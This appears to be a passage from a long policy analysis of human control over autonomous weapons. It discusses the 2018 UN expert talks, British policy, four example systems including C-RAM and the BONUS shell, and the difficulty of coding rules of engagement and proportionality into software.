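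Knut Dörmann, then chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the August session that autonomous weapons make reviews difficult in four ways, which the UN report lists briefly. One is knowing when a review is needed. A new missile plainly needs one, but a change to an existing weapon may need one too, since a few lines of code can alter what it attacks. The group's agreed text calls for a review of modifications that significantly change a weapon's use. An update that alters the drone's behaviour but not its official purpose might not be covered.

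Reviewers also have to settle their criteria. Dörmann listed the law of armed conflict, other treaties, the operating environment, ethical considerations and the Martens clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Two reviewers could disagree about the same drone if only one gave weight to public conscience. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, suggested that reviewers examine a weapon's capacity for meaningful human control. That would make control part of the legal check, but states would first have to agree on what such control involves.

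Each state largely decides how to conduct its weapons reviews, and Dörmann stressed that reviewers need enough expertise. Lawyers alone would struggle to assess image-recognition software. Delegations noted that few reviews are public, which makes it hard for other governments to judge their quality. Some worried that international verification would interfere in a state's affairs.

Dörmann's remaining difficulty was that tests cannot reproduce every situation an autonomous weapon will meet. Reviewers therefore have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and Article 36 gives no guidance on that.

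### Weapons that go on learning

In April, the delegations raised the question of whether a self-learning weapon needs a new review each time it changes, which is also an open question for the defender of the ICRC blog post. The chair's summary does not answer it. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn only from fixed training data, from adaptive systems, which keep updating after deployment. Developers can measure a static system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. An adaptive system's certification may lose its value in conditions that the tests did not cover, and an enemy can use camouflage or deception to distort what the system learns. The article describes recent attacks in Ukraine by drones that apparently had no human operator, but does not count them as cases of weapons adapting in battle.

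Lawyers can't review every new version of a weapon that updates itself hourly. A state could switch off learning in the field, collect the data and review each new version before release. This slows updates but keeps the review meaningful. The alternative, suggested below the ICRC post, is to restrict in advance what the weapon may learn, but it is harder to show that such limits will hold than to measure how a fixed version performs. Some delegations wanted to go further and bar any weapon from acquiring the ability to repurpose itself automatically and repeatedly.

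Any change that could affect what a weapon attacks, or how reliably it recognises its targets, needs a full review, but trivial changes do not. A weapon that never learns can also need another review when it is used in a new setting, for example when a navy lends an air-defence gun to troops defending a town. Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic have drawn on other fields of regulation to suggest automatic continuing review, with a further review whenever new evidence of harm appears.

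### Whether spreading control weakens it

When many people share control, each of them can rely on somebody else. The drone's programmers don't program it to recognize tents because they expect a commander to check the valley. The lawyers approve the drone because they expect commanders to have recent pictures. Officials then drop the expensive radio link because the drone has passed its review. The commander assumes that a weapon with so many approvals can cope with a few civilians. The families are left unprotected even though everyone involved has exercised some control.

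The chair's summary replies that accountability applies at every stage, which is sound in principle as an answer about responsibility. Accountability may also help prevent mistakes, since testers who expect to answer for a careless trial have a reason to take care, but it does not ensure that anybody notices the tents.

Investigators would also have to trace a failure to its source. The mock inquiry gives the British position some support. Its interviewees looked for accountability in many places, and Jayanti and Avin concluded that the debate about meaningful human control focuses too much on the final targeting decision. They also warned that geopolitical pressure and financial incentives could erode standards during a weapon's life, and recommended better reporting and legal and ethical training for everyone who works on a weapon. Their evidence consists of preliminary findings about an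 imaginary death, so it is more useful for showing where investigators would look than for judging whether the system would have saved anyone.

Britain later answered part of the objection in its 2024 submission to the UN, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which denied that a life-cycle approach shifts the commander's accountability on to developers. It said that developers must work to a specification that lets users rely on the weapon, and that after deployment accountability lies with trained operators and with commanders at every level. A commander may therefore answer for limits that other people chose years earlier, which is fair only if the commander understands those limits and is free to refuse the weapon.

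Assessment, the last stage, is supposed to reveal problems missed at the earlier stages. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the people who design and review the next version of a weapon will not learn about the deaths most relevant to their work.

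### Strong design and no control in use

Suppose the drone has excellent sensors and has passed every test, but nobody studies the valley before launch or can reach the drone afterwards. If control is the sum of the control at each stage, enough of it in design could make up for having none during use. At a House of Lords hearing recorded by UK Parliament, a questioner described a similar argument that autonomous weapons are permissible as long as some relevant human control remains "somewhere in the system". The example was a ship defending itself in an obvious battle, where it is relatively easy to comply with the law.

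Britain does not go quite that far. Its 2024 submission says that human judgement will always be necessary throughout a weapon's development and use, so a weapon used without any human decision would not meet this standard. But launching a weapon is such a decision, and the submission does not say how much the person who launches it must know, or require that anyone be able to stop it afterwards. Two states' legal reviews had already approved an anti-tank shell whose submunitions nobody can call off, although people select the target area.

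Under this position, a well-designed drone that flies beyond recall would therefore probably be acceptable, provided that a trained commander had authorised the mission and considered flying beyond recall appropriate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called a similar Dutch approach, under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, "overly permissive". But they also faulted attempts to find one formula for every weapon and use. The United Nations (2019) summary of the following year's talks records a view that human judgements must be made close in time to the attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) agrees, because the facts behind a proportionality judgement change quickly.

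Setting a minimum level of human control for the use stage would fix most of this. States could agree that good design may add to a commander's assessment of the target area but never replace it. The life-cycle view would lose little, since it already counts that assessment as one of its stages. But it would come much closer to requiring human control over each attack, and Britain has preferred not to specify how much control is needed.

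### British policy since 2018

The current wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the policy's recognition that states need to draw lines. It objected, however, that the policy set no limits on how long or over what area a weapon operates, and did not address whether users must understand its target profiles, the stored descriptions that trigger an attack. Three months after the policy was published, the defence minister Baroness Goldie told Parliament that officials were still working out the details of "context-appropriate human involvement".

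Britain's 2024 submission supplied some of the missing detail. It says that the type and timing of human involvement depend on factors such as the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the time available. Involvement must also produce "meaningful human control", a phrase that supporters of stricter rules had long used. Britain judges that control by whether it satisfies British policies and ethical principles and the law of armed conflict. The submission also extends the life-cycle approach to any change, after a weapon enters service, in the weapon, its context of use or its intended environment. This deals with the problem of updates better than the group did in 2018.

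The UK government also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. The scope of this pledge depends on what human involvement Britain considers appropriate. If the ministry decided that a mission needed no human involvement after launch, a drone built for that mission would not count as fully autonomous.

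Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for Asgard, a programme to help the army find and strike targets faster. The ministry describes this software as support for human decisions.

The armed forces minister, Al Carns, went further that May, telling the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same constraints, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that he made the remarks at a forum on military drones in Riga. He said that a human should normally oversee operations, and pointed out that some British missiles already find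 and strike their targets with little human involvement.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. The published policy, however, requires only that human involvement be appropriate to the context. Carns could therefore say, as in.gr also reports, that the remarks did not contradict government policy. The remarks may no longer reflect ministers' thinking. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that by September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary since the start of the summer.

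## Four weapons shown to the group and how each standard judges them

Delegations also presented four weapons in 2018, so the four standards can be tested on real cases. The United States described a defence against rockets, artillery and mortars and a system for clearing sea mines, and Sweden described an anti-tank shell. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the first American presentation to 11 April and the other two to 28 August. The UN report also describes an armed underwater vessel but does not name the state that presented it.

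The presenters did not pick their examples neutrally. The mine-clearing talk, for instance, aimed to show how autonomy can protect people when time is very short (U.S. Mission Geneva, *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures*, 2018). All four systems target objects rather than individual people, although tanks and warships have crews.

### C-RAM: a gun against rockets and mortar shells

U.S. Mission Geneva's *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) identifies the first system as C-RAM, short for Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar. It defends military bases with a land version of the Phalanx naval gun. Its programming handles the fast work of detecting an incoming projectile, tracking it and aiming. People decide where to put the gun and when to switch it on. According to the UN report, operators also oversee the system, provide some inputs and can intervene.

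The last chance to stop a particular shot comes just before the gun fires. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that operators of air defences often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that the Phalanx guns on British ships can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

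Hesitation is dangerous here too, because a rocket that nobody shoots down lands on the base. In August 2021, C-RAM hit one of five rockets fired at Kabul airport during the American evacuation, according to DefenseMirror's *US Military Used C-RAM System to Down One in Five Rockets* (2021).

The case for leaving the gun on automatic would change if it also fired back at the source of incoming munitions. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers who study the regulation of autonomous weapons, asked delegations to compare such a system with one that only intercepts. It suggested that control over the interceptor could come partly from its design. An incoming mortar shell is always a proper target, whoever fired it, but there may be civilians at the place it came from, and the radar track gives no information about them.

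### BONUS: a shell that searches for four seconds

The UN report does not name the Swedish shell either. Surber's *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* gives the title of Sweden's talk as "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?", and the specifications point to BONUS, a 155 mm artillery shell made by Swedish and French companies. The delegations heard that each of its two submunitions scans an area 200 metres across and that the weapon had been in service for fifteen years. BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017) gives the same scan area, and Gerhardsson's *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (2002) gives 2003 as the year the first unit would have the weapon. However, the report mentions heat and radar sensors, whereas BONUS uses infrared and a laser, so "radar" may be a mistake for the laser.

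*155mm Bonus*, a page by the French manufacturer KNDS, describes the firing sequence. The crew sets the range and target profiles, then fires. A timer ejects two cylinders from the shell over the target area, and eight seconds later the cylinders release the submunitions. These unfold small wings and spin downwards at 45 metres a second, scanning the ground in a tightening spiral. Gerhardsson's slides show the search beginning 175 metres up, which leaves about 3.9 seconds before impact.

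Jenzen-Jones (2021) explains in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* that in the current version, the laser rejects anything too tall, too low or too wide to be an armoured vehicle, and the infrared signal must also fit. If both sensors match, the submunition fires a metal slug through the vehicle's thin roof armour. It destroys itself if it finds no match. Gerhardsson reported 16 hits and three false alarms in a test of 25 submunitions of the earlier version, which had no laser profile sensor.

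The person's role is to choose where to fire. According to the UN report, nobody can control or abort the weapon after it has released its submunitions. In practice, the last chance to stop it comes earlier, before the gun fires, because the shell is unguided and its timer is running from then on. Sweden's presenter argued that the precision is worth having because a slug that must hit its target affects a smaller area than an ordinary explosive warhead. That would matter to the families camped beside the radar truck, because an ordinary high-explosive shell might kill them even if the gunners had aimed perfectly.

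### The underwater vessel and its ship register

The third system, then still under development, is an autonomous vessel with torpedoes, sonar and a stored register of ships. It compares its sonar readings with the register to tell civilian ships from military ones. If it identifies a ship as civilian, it does not launch a torpedo, or it diverts one already on its way.

Nearly everything the delegations heard about this weapon was part of its programming. The UN summary mentions no human decision, although somebody must at least send the vessel to sea. It also mentions no way for a person to call off an attack. The last means of stopping one is the software, which can still turn the torpedo aside.

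Unlike BONUS, the torpedo can be diverted in mid-run, which could save a ferry. But a register, like the list of hospitals in the drone's programming, protects only what somebody has entered, and a fishing boat may not appear in it. Knowing that a ship belongs to a navy is also not enough to justify an attack, because a navy's hospital ships are protected and a warship may have surrendered or stopped to pick up survivors. The summary does not specify what the vessel does when a sound matches nothing in the register. A cautious designer would make it hold its fire, but one worried about enemy submarines might not.

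### The mine-clearing system

The mine-clearing system is an unmanned boat that carries underwater drones and mine neutralisers. Its software plans the drones' routes and keeps them out of each other's way. The drones find and identify mines by themselves and send the data back to the boat, which launches a neutraliser. The neutraliser travels to the spot, checks that the object is a mine and disables it.

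People choose the waters, and an operator on a mother ship can abort the mission. That could mean stopping a neutraliser in its last few metres, or only ending the operation as a whole. Radio barely travels through sea water, so stopping a single neutraliser would need a cable or a sound signal.

Requiring human approval would also disrupt this system least, because a mine on the seabed stays where it is and an operator could look at the sonar picture for ten minutes without losing the target. The delay would matter more in the emergency the American presenters had in mind, when ships are waiting to pass through the minefield.

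### The standards applied

The table judges each system by what the delegations heard and by the makers' data for the shell.

| System | Programmed control | Appropriate human judgement | Control per attack | Control per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM | Met | Met, on the American view that speed justifies a smaller human role | Met if the commander sets the sector and hours of operation and knows what else is flying there | Met only if the operator has time to stop the gun |
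| BONUS shell | Met | Probably met if someone has just observed the target area | Met if the commander has recent information about the area | Not met, except arguably when the firer aims at a lone vehicle |
| Underwater vessel | Met | Unclear, and dependent on the traffic in those waters | Met only if the commander limits the patrol's area and duration | Not met as described, because only the software can stop an attack |
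| Mine-clearing system | Met | Met, if the operator understands what the drones report | Met if an officer chooses the waters and the period | Met if the order to abort reaches the neutraliser in time |

All four systems pass programmed control, so a government using that standard has no reason to treat them differently. Control per target separates them, but the results are odd. BONUS fails, although lawyers in two states approved the shell and each submunition searches a circle only 200 metres across. C-RAM passes if the operator has the means and enough time to stop the gun, though "enough time" may be only two seconds.

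Most of the systems meet the standard of control per attack only under certain conditions. Nearly all of these conditions concern the commander and the place, so manufacturers cannot build that kind of control into a weapon. For example, the same shell can meet the standard after a patrol has watched the road, but fail it if the gunners fire at a grid reference from the previous week.

### Three hectares and a hundred square kilometres

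A circle 200 metres across has an area of π × 100², or about 31,400 square metres (3.1 hectares), a little more than four football pitches. The two submunitions together cover twice that area if their circles do not overlap.

Another weapon has the same sensors and stored tank profile, but it also has wings and enough fuel to search 100 square kilometres, roughly the area of the city of Paris, for two hours. It searches an area about 3,200 times as large for about 1,800 times as long. Its targeting instructions are the same, so the two weapons are equally acceptable under the standard of programmed control.

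They are very different for the commander. Suppose civilian vehicles are scattered at random, averaging one per square kilometre. A given BONUS circle has about a 3 per cent chance of containing one, and an observer with binoculars can reduce that risk further by checking the circle. The larger area contains about a hundred civilian vehicles at launch. No observer can check them all, and any of them may drive up beside a tank.

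The length of the search matters as much as its area. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres during the shell's four-second search, but during the larger weapon's two-hour search it could cross the whole area several times. At the August session, Knut Dörmann of the Red Cross argued, in Surber's account, that a machine which initiates its own attack necessarily makes the place and time of the attack uncertain. That uncertainty is small with BONUS, but with the larger weapon the commander knows only that an attack may occur somewhere in a city-sized area within the two hours.

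The four-second search time makes the shell look slightly better than it is, because the commander decides to fire before the search begins. A shell fired at a target 30 kilometres away takes more than a minute to arrive, and in one minute the bus travels 830 metres. The observer's report may already be several minutes old when the gun is loaded. The relevant period therefore runs from the last good look at the target area to the strike.

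BONUS could in theory also cover 100 square kilometres, but it would take about 1,600 shells, each with its own aiming point. Jenzen-Jones quotes an American estimate from 2002 of 25,000 to 35,000 dollars a shell, so the shells would cost 40 to 56 million dollars. Few commanders would spend that on ground they had not looked at. With the long-range searcher, a commander makes one launch decision, without that expense or the need to choose 1,600 aiming points.

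Limiting only the area or only the time would not be enough. A landmine covers a few square metres, but it may stay active for years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Some air-dropped sensor weapons search only briefly but over a large area. Near Kirkuk in April 2003, according to Jenzen-Jones, an American air controller requested 16 CBU-105 bombs against Iraqi forces along a four-kilometre ridge. Each bomb carries 40 small warheads that search for at most eight seconds, so the request amounted to 640 separate searches, which together covered far more ground than a single shell does.

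No fixed number of hectares is safe everywhere, because a hundred square kilometres of empty ocean may hold fewer civilians than three hectares of a market town. Area and duration still matter because they limit what a commander can find out. A commander can know what is in a small area for a short time, and control per attack requires that knowledge.

### Whether accepted weapons set a precedent

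The delegations could not agree on whether the talks should cover existing weapons. Some said the talks concerned only future systems, and others replied that the systems in question already existed. They also debated whether the group's mandate covered close-in defences such as Phalanx. A state can defend a new weapon more easily if it can describe the weapon as a better version of an accepted one.

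The United States used precedent in this way in its August paper, which named HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, and SMArt 155, a German shell similar to BONUS, as common weapons that sense categories of targets they have been programmed to find. The United States held that these weapons had increased states' control over force. Russia wanted to leave accepted weapons out of any definition, which would also have kept them out of any new rule. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics professor invited as an independent expert, cited the Granit anti-ship missile of the 1980s as proof that machines working as a group can make effective decisions.

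The precedents do limit what a sensible standard can require. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns against defining control in a way that rules out weapons nobody objects to. Supporters of requiring a person to choose each target would have to ban the BONUS shell, make an exception for it, or argue that aiming at a small, recently observed area is close enough to choosing a target.

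The negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a point in its favour. The convention bans shells and bombs that scatter explosive submunitions, but it exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Jenzen-Jones finds that BONUS qualifies for the exemption. The CBU-105 does not, because it carries too many warheads and they are too light.

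This exemption is the best precedent the American side could cite, although the United States has not joined the treaty. Its text refers to indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger of unexploded submunitions, but it does not cover how much a commander must know or how long a weapon may search. A winged submunition that searched for targets for two hours could therefore meet all of its conditions.

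A pilot normally fires a HARM, an anti-radar missile, at radars known or expected to be in a particular place. Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed in the 1980s, also looks for radar signals, but it is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The target description is much the same for both, so a government that had accepted HARM could treat it as a precedent and accept Harpy by the same reasoning, and then a Harpy that flew further and stayed up all day. The drone over the valley is a weapon of this kind.

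Bode argues that practice of this sort has already lowered the level of human control that states regard as normal. Alongside written law, the way armed forces design and use weapons can create social norms, which are shared and often unspoken ideas of what is appropriate. From the 1960s onwards, engineers automated more air defence tasks because missiles had become too fast for gunners, and operators went from actively controlling a weapon to supervising it. By one estimate, 89 states now have such defences. Bode found that operators can lose track of the situation, misunderstand what a complex system is doing, or have too little time to judge, and that these problems contributed to the shooting down of airliners and friendly aircraft.

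No meeting of states ever decided that two seconds of supervision was enough. Each improvement was a response to a real threat, but it also reduced the human role. Bode's evidence is a good reason to doubt the entry "met" for C-RAM under control per target, because a person can be present and have the authority to stop the gun but still be unable to judge whether to stop it.

The argument is less convincing as an account of what states have accepted in general. A navy that sets a gun to fire automatically at missiles has accepted a short decision time because waiting might sink the ship. It has not agreed that the same two seconds would be enough when the target is a truck in an inhabited valley. Two states also conducted legal reviews of BONUS before it entered service, even if the cluster munitions treaty did not address the question of control.

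Accepted practice therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the American paper draws. It shows that states will let a machine choose among military objects when the search is short and confined, or when any delay would kill the people the machine protects. It offers little support for long searches over wide, populated areas, where the standards of programmed control and control over each attack lead to different judgments.

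### What is known about recent use

C-RAM is still in service, and the role of its human operators is unusually well documented. A photo caption reproduced on warlike.info's *Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar* places a US Army C-RAM at Union III, a base in Iraq, on 4 April 2025. The caption is evidence that the army relied on the system there, but it doesn't show that the system fired that day. If the crew worked as the Americans described in Geneva, they supervised an automated gun and could intervene.

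BONUS has apparently seen combat. Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that nobody had used it in battle, but KNDS now advertises it as combat-proven by the French army, without giving a date or place. Whatever the circumstances, the shell's design would have prevented anyone from recalling the submunitions.

Newer loitering munitions are harder to judge because many have both a manual and an automatic mode. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack without a data link to an operator. Bode recounts that the manufacturer insisted that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Watts, who compiled catalogues of such weapons from public sources, concluded that outsiders generally cannot verify whether an operator authorised a strike. In November 2026 the Turkish broadcaster Anews made a similar point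 about military systems.

This uncertainty weakens both sides' arguments based on practice. If nobody outside the unit knows how much control people had in drone warfare, a state cannot show that others have accepted that level of control, and a critic cannot show that it has fallen. Watts suggested that governments could follow the example of the American C-RAM presentation and publish how people and software share the work in each weapon.

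## Whether rules of engagement can be written for a machine

The case for programmed control depends on engineers being able to turn a commander's orders into instructions a weapon can carry out. Of the experts who addressed the group in 2018, only the engineer Anthony Gillespie discussed this in relation to rules of engagement, and he sounded less confident in August than in April.

In April, according to the UN report, Gillespie described targeting as a chain of tasks (observe, orient, decide, act) with a decision after each one. A machine that performs one of these tasks needs criteria for success, probably drawn from the rules of engagement, so that it stays within bounds people have set. He thought engineers should also be able to define how much authority a machine has for each decision. In August he asked where people could acceptably be left out of the chain, and questioned whether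 anyone could put rules of engagement into a form machines can use.

The two statements are compatible. In April Gillespie described what a machine would need, and in August he doubted whether people could supply it.

### Authority that stops at a limit

Gillespie later set out a scheme of delegated authority in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), which is about such teams in general and mentions weapons only briefly. The scheme uses 4D/RCS, an architecture that engineers devised for military organisations, from high command down to the moving parts of a vehicle. Each node in the architecture is a person, a machine or a mixture of the two, and reports to a single node on the level above, which gives it a task and the criteria for success.

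Every node has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may carry out without asking its superior. Everything outside that range is forbidden. A node that receives a task works through these steps:

1. It checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. It compares its sensor data with a model of its surroundings and predicts what several possible plans would lead to.
3. It ranks the plans against the success criteria.
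4. It checks that it has the authority to carry out the best plan. If it does not, it tries another.
5. If it has authority for none of them, it goes into a safe mode and informs its superior.

In the example of the drone over the valley, the navigation node might have the power to turn, climb and take pictures. The firing node might have the power to attack a radar truck with nobody near it, and would have to refer every other case to an officer.

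The scheme also allows for learning software. A learning algorithm can propose a plan, but the node ranks it with the others and applies the same check of authority. Gillespie argues that the node can then behave unpredictably without exceeding its limits. The argument is convincing for a limit such as "do not fire outside the valley", which the node can check against its position. It is much less convincing for "do not fire at civilians", because the node would have to check the plan with the same recogniser that produced it.

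The architecture also leaves open how much authority a machine should have. One government could let the firing node attack any radar in the valley, and another could make it refer every target to a person. Governments could therefore use Gillespie's scheme to write down any of the four standards, from programmed control to control per target. For weapons, the two main technical problems he names are keeping a reliable link to the weapon and reliably telling targets from civilian objects. He also doesn't solve the problem of translating a person's instructions from ordinary language into the machine's.

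### One rule, clause by clause

The rule below is invented because some rules of engagement are secret, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out. It covers the four points that Matthew King, a US Air Force lawyer, listed at a side event at the 2018 talks: whether the target is valid, whether the attacker has authority to strike it, how much collateral damage to expect, and what other precautions are feasible. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* reports his list.

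> Between 06:00 and 08:00 you may attack enemy air-defence radars in the valley south of the bridge, once two sensors have identified them. You may also attack any other vehicle that shows hostile intent. Do not strike within 300 metres of a site on the no-strike list. Do not attack anyone who is surrendering. Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

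Several of these clauses are easy to turn into code:

| Clause | What the program checks | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Between 06:00 and 08:00 | The time at which the drone would hit the target | A decision that the limit applies to the strike and not just to the launch |
| In the valley south of the bridge | Whether the target's coordinates lie inside a stored outline | The outline, and a margin for blast and navigation errors |
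| Enemy air-defence radars | Whether the signal's frequency and pulses match a stored entry | The list of emitters, and how close a match has to be |
| Two sensors | Whether the radar receiver and the camera both report a match | A decision about what happens when cloud blocks the camera |
| No-strike list | The distance from the point of impact to every listed site | An up-to-date list |

Even here the programmer has to settle questions that the order leaves open. For example, if the drone's estimate of its position can be 40 metres out, the program must set a limit of 340 metres from a hospital to guarantee 300. But this is ordinary engineering, and testers can check each condition on a test range. A program will also check a target against every one of a thousand listed sites, while a tired officer might skip one.

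The wording of a rule can also cause trouble. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) give an example rule that requires a military surveillance drone to check a vehicle with at least two sensors and confirm "that it is a friendly asset" before any engagement. They presumably meant the opposite. A soldier would correct the slip, but a program that followed the text literally would engage only friendly vehicles.

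The remaining clauses are harder to code.

No sensor can measure hostile intent, so the programmer has to use outward signs instead. A sign such as "drives towards our troops at more than 50 kilometres an hour and does not stop after a warning" is easy to code. But a family fleeing from shelling might fit that description, and a gunman waiting in a parked car would not. Adding more signs might reduce these errors, but the coded rule would still differ from the one the commander issued, and the commander might not have agreed to it.

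The law protects people who are in the enemy's power, who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness. In a 2019 briefing on the targeting of people, Article 36 called it highly questionable whether algorithms could adequately capture such categories, because applying them requires judging the particular circumstances. The drone's camera might pick out a crew standing beside the truck with their hands up, but it could not see an unconscious driver in the cab. Article 36 makes a similar point about civilians who take part in fighting. Detecting a gun does not make the person holding it a lawful target, even if the software also takes clothes, gestures and location into account.

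The expected military advantage of an attack can change after a drone has been given its target. Suppose the target is a radar in a valley that friendly aircraft are due to cross at 07:30. If the air force cancels the flight at 07:00, destroying the radar achieves far less. The drone's sensors cannot detect this, however good they are, because nothing in the valley has changed. Someone at headquarters would have to remember that the value assigned to the target was out of date and send the drone a new one.

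**Proportionality.** Software can roughly estimate civilian harm. If the drone detects six people in the tents and estimates that each has a 50% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is three. To apply the proportionality rule, the software would have to weigh those deaths against the value of the radar, and the law gives no formula for doing so.

A commander could instead set a limit, such as forbidding the drone to strike if it expects more than one civilian death. A program can apply that limit, but the rule of proportionality also depends on the military value of the target. The limit would allow a strike expected to kill one civilian to destroy a radar that no longer matters, but forbid one expected to kill two to stop a missile launcher that is about to fire on a town. A limit of zero would be safer, because it would leave no known harm to weigh against the military gain. It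 would also be stricter than the law, depend on the drone detecting everyone there, and encourage the enemy to park near civilians.

The American paper avoids most of these problems by leaving the legal assessments to the commander, who would have to settle the harder clauses before launch.

### Interpretation, confident errors and learning

Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur in Belgium thought the difficulty was one of principle. According to the UN report, he told the April panel that software with an ethical component might generate legal databases and supply information that helps people decide, but that it could not replace a judge, because somebody has to interpret the law in each new situation.

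This objection is strong against coding the last clauses of the rule but weak against coding the first ones, because establishing that 310 metres is more than 300 requires no interpretation. Officers and lawyers can also settle some questions of interpretation in advance, such as whether an armed police post counts as a military objective, but only those they foresee.

Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, made a more practical objection in August. He said that deep learning systems, which learn from large numbers of examples, can be highly accurate and still make glaring errors, and can assign high confidence to plainly wrong answers. He considered this a reason to keep human judgement in the use of force.

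Misplaced confidence matters because the law requires attackers to treat a person as protected when in doubt. The obvious way to program this is to forbid the weapon to fire below a set confidence score, but the score measures only how strongly the software favours its own answer. If the threshold is 99 per cent and the software is 99 per cent confident that a school bus is a troop carrier, the rule will not protect the bus.

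Shroff also discussed the possibility that AI could help prevent war crimes. One cautious way would be to let software veto an attack but never authorise one. Missing a target because of a mistaken veto would be less harmful than killing the families in the tents because of a mistaken authorisation.

Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was more hopeful about learning systems. She told the April panel that civilian industry was moving away from systems based on written rules, which she considered easier to hack. She said a learning system could become fully autonomous by optimising for aims such as minimal harm, and could reinforce proportionality, necessity and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. She suggested that armed forces might combine written rules with learning, and she worried about algorithms whose decisions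 nobody can explain.

Fung's case is strongest for recognition. Nobody can write down what a truck looks like from every angle and in every light, so a system that learns from pictures will do better than one that follows a written description. Mary Cummings of Duke University expected even more from the technology. She thought autonomous weapons would be far more discriminating than people if engineers solved the existing problems of computer perception, because people are slow to perceive a situation and react to it.

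Machine learning helps less with proportionality. A weapon that only minimised civilian harm would never fire, so somebody has to specify how much harm a given military gain can justify. Engineers could try to avoid specifying this by training the software on past decisions by commanders and lawyers. They would need records of many cases, including those where the commander held fire, and the software would also learn any mistakes and inconsistencies in those decisions.

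### The same code in different traffic

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a paper for the 2019 talks, drew on a June 2018 meeting with independent technical experts. It distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability can mean knowing how the system works or knowing what will result.

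The Red Cross argued that the results of using any autonomous weapon are somewhat unpredictable, because the weapon is triggered by its surroundings. Machine learning also makes it less certain how the weapon works, since users often cannot find out how it reached an answer. The Red Cross also warned that an enemy can trick learning systems with false inputs, so Fung's point about hacking does not clearly favour these systems. It said that machines recognise images without understanding context, and therefore make mistakes a human never would.

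An invented example shows how much can change even if the recogniser works as well as in its tests. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and that drones attack every vehicle it identifies as military. The commander approves the mission when the area contains 20 military trucks and 980 civilian vehicles. Later, 18 of the trucks leave and 18 civilian vehicles take their place.

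| | At approval | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 980 | 998 |
| Strikes on military trucks | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| Strikes on civilian vehicles | 980 × 0.001 = 0.98 | 998 × 0.001 ≈ 1 |
| Share of strikes that hit civilians | 0.98 ÷ 19.98 ≈ 5% | 1 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 34% |

The figures are averages over many such missions. The share of strikes that hit civilians has risen from one in twenty to about one in three, although the code is the same. Half the strikes would hit civilians if there were 950 civilian vehicles for every military truck, and all of them would if the last two trucks left as well.

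The number of civilian vehicles hit is about one each time, but the military gain has fallen from 19 trucks to two. A commander who judged the first result proportionate has not judged whether the second is.

The example favours the recogniser by assuming that its error rates are the same as in the tests. Suppose that 40 of the 998 civilian vehicles are old army lorries bought by an aid agency, and that the recogniser mistakes half of them for military trucks. The drones then attack about 21 civilian vehicles and two military ones, so more than nine strikes in ten hit civilians. The rate of 0.1 per cent was accurate for the vehicles in the tests, but the tests did not include aid lorries.

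Testers would also find it hard to establish that the error rate is so low. For them to be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, the recogniser would have to classify about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. For 0.01 per cent, it would have to classify about 30,000. The vehicles would have to be a fair sample of those where the drones will fly, and the testers may not know where that is.

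### Programming the drone to stop and ask

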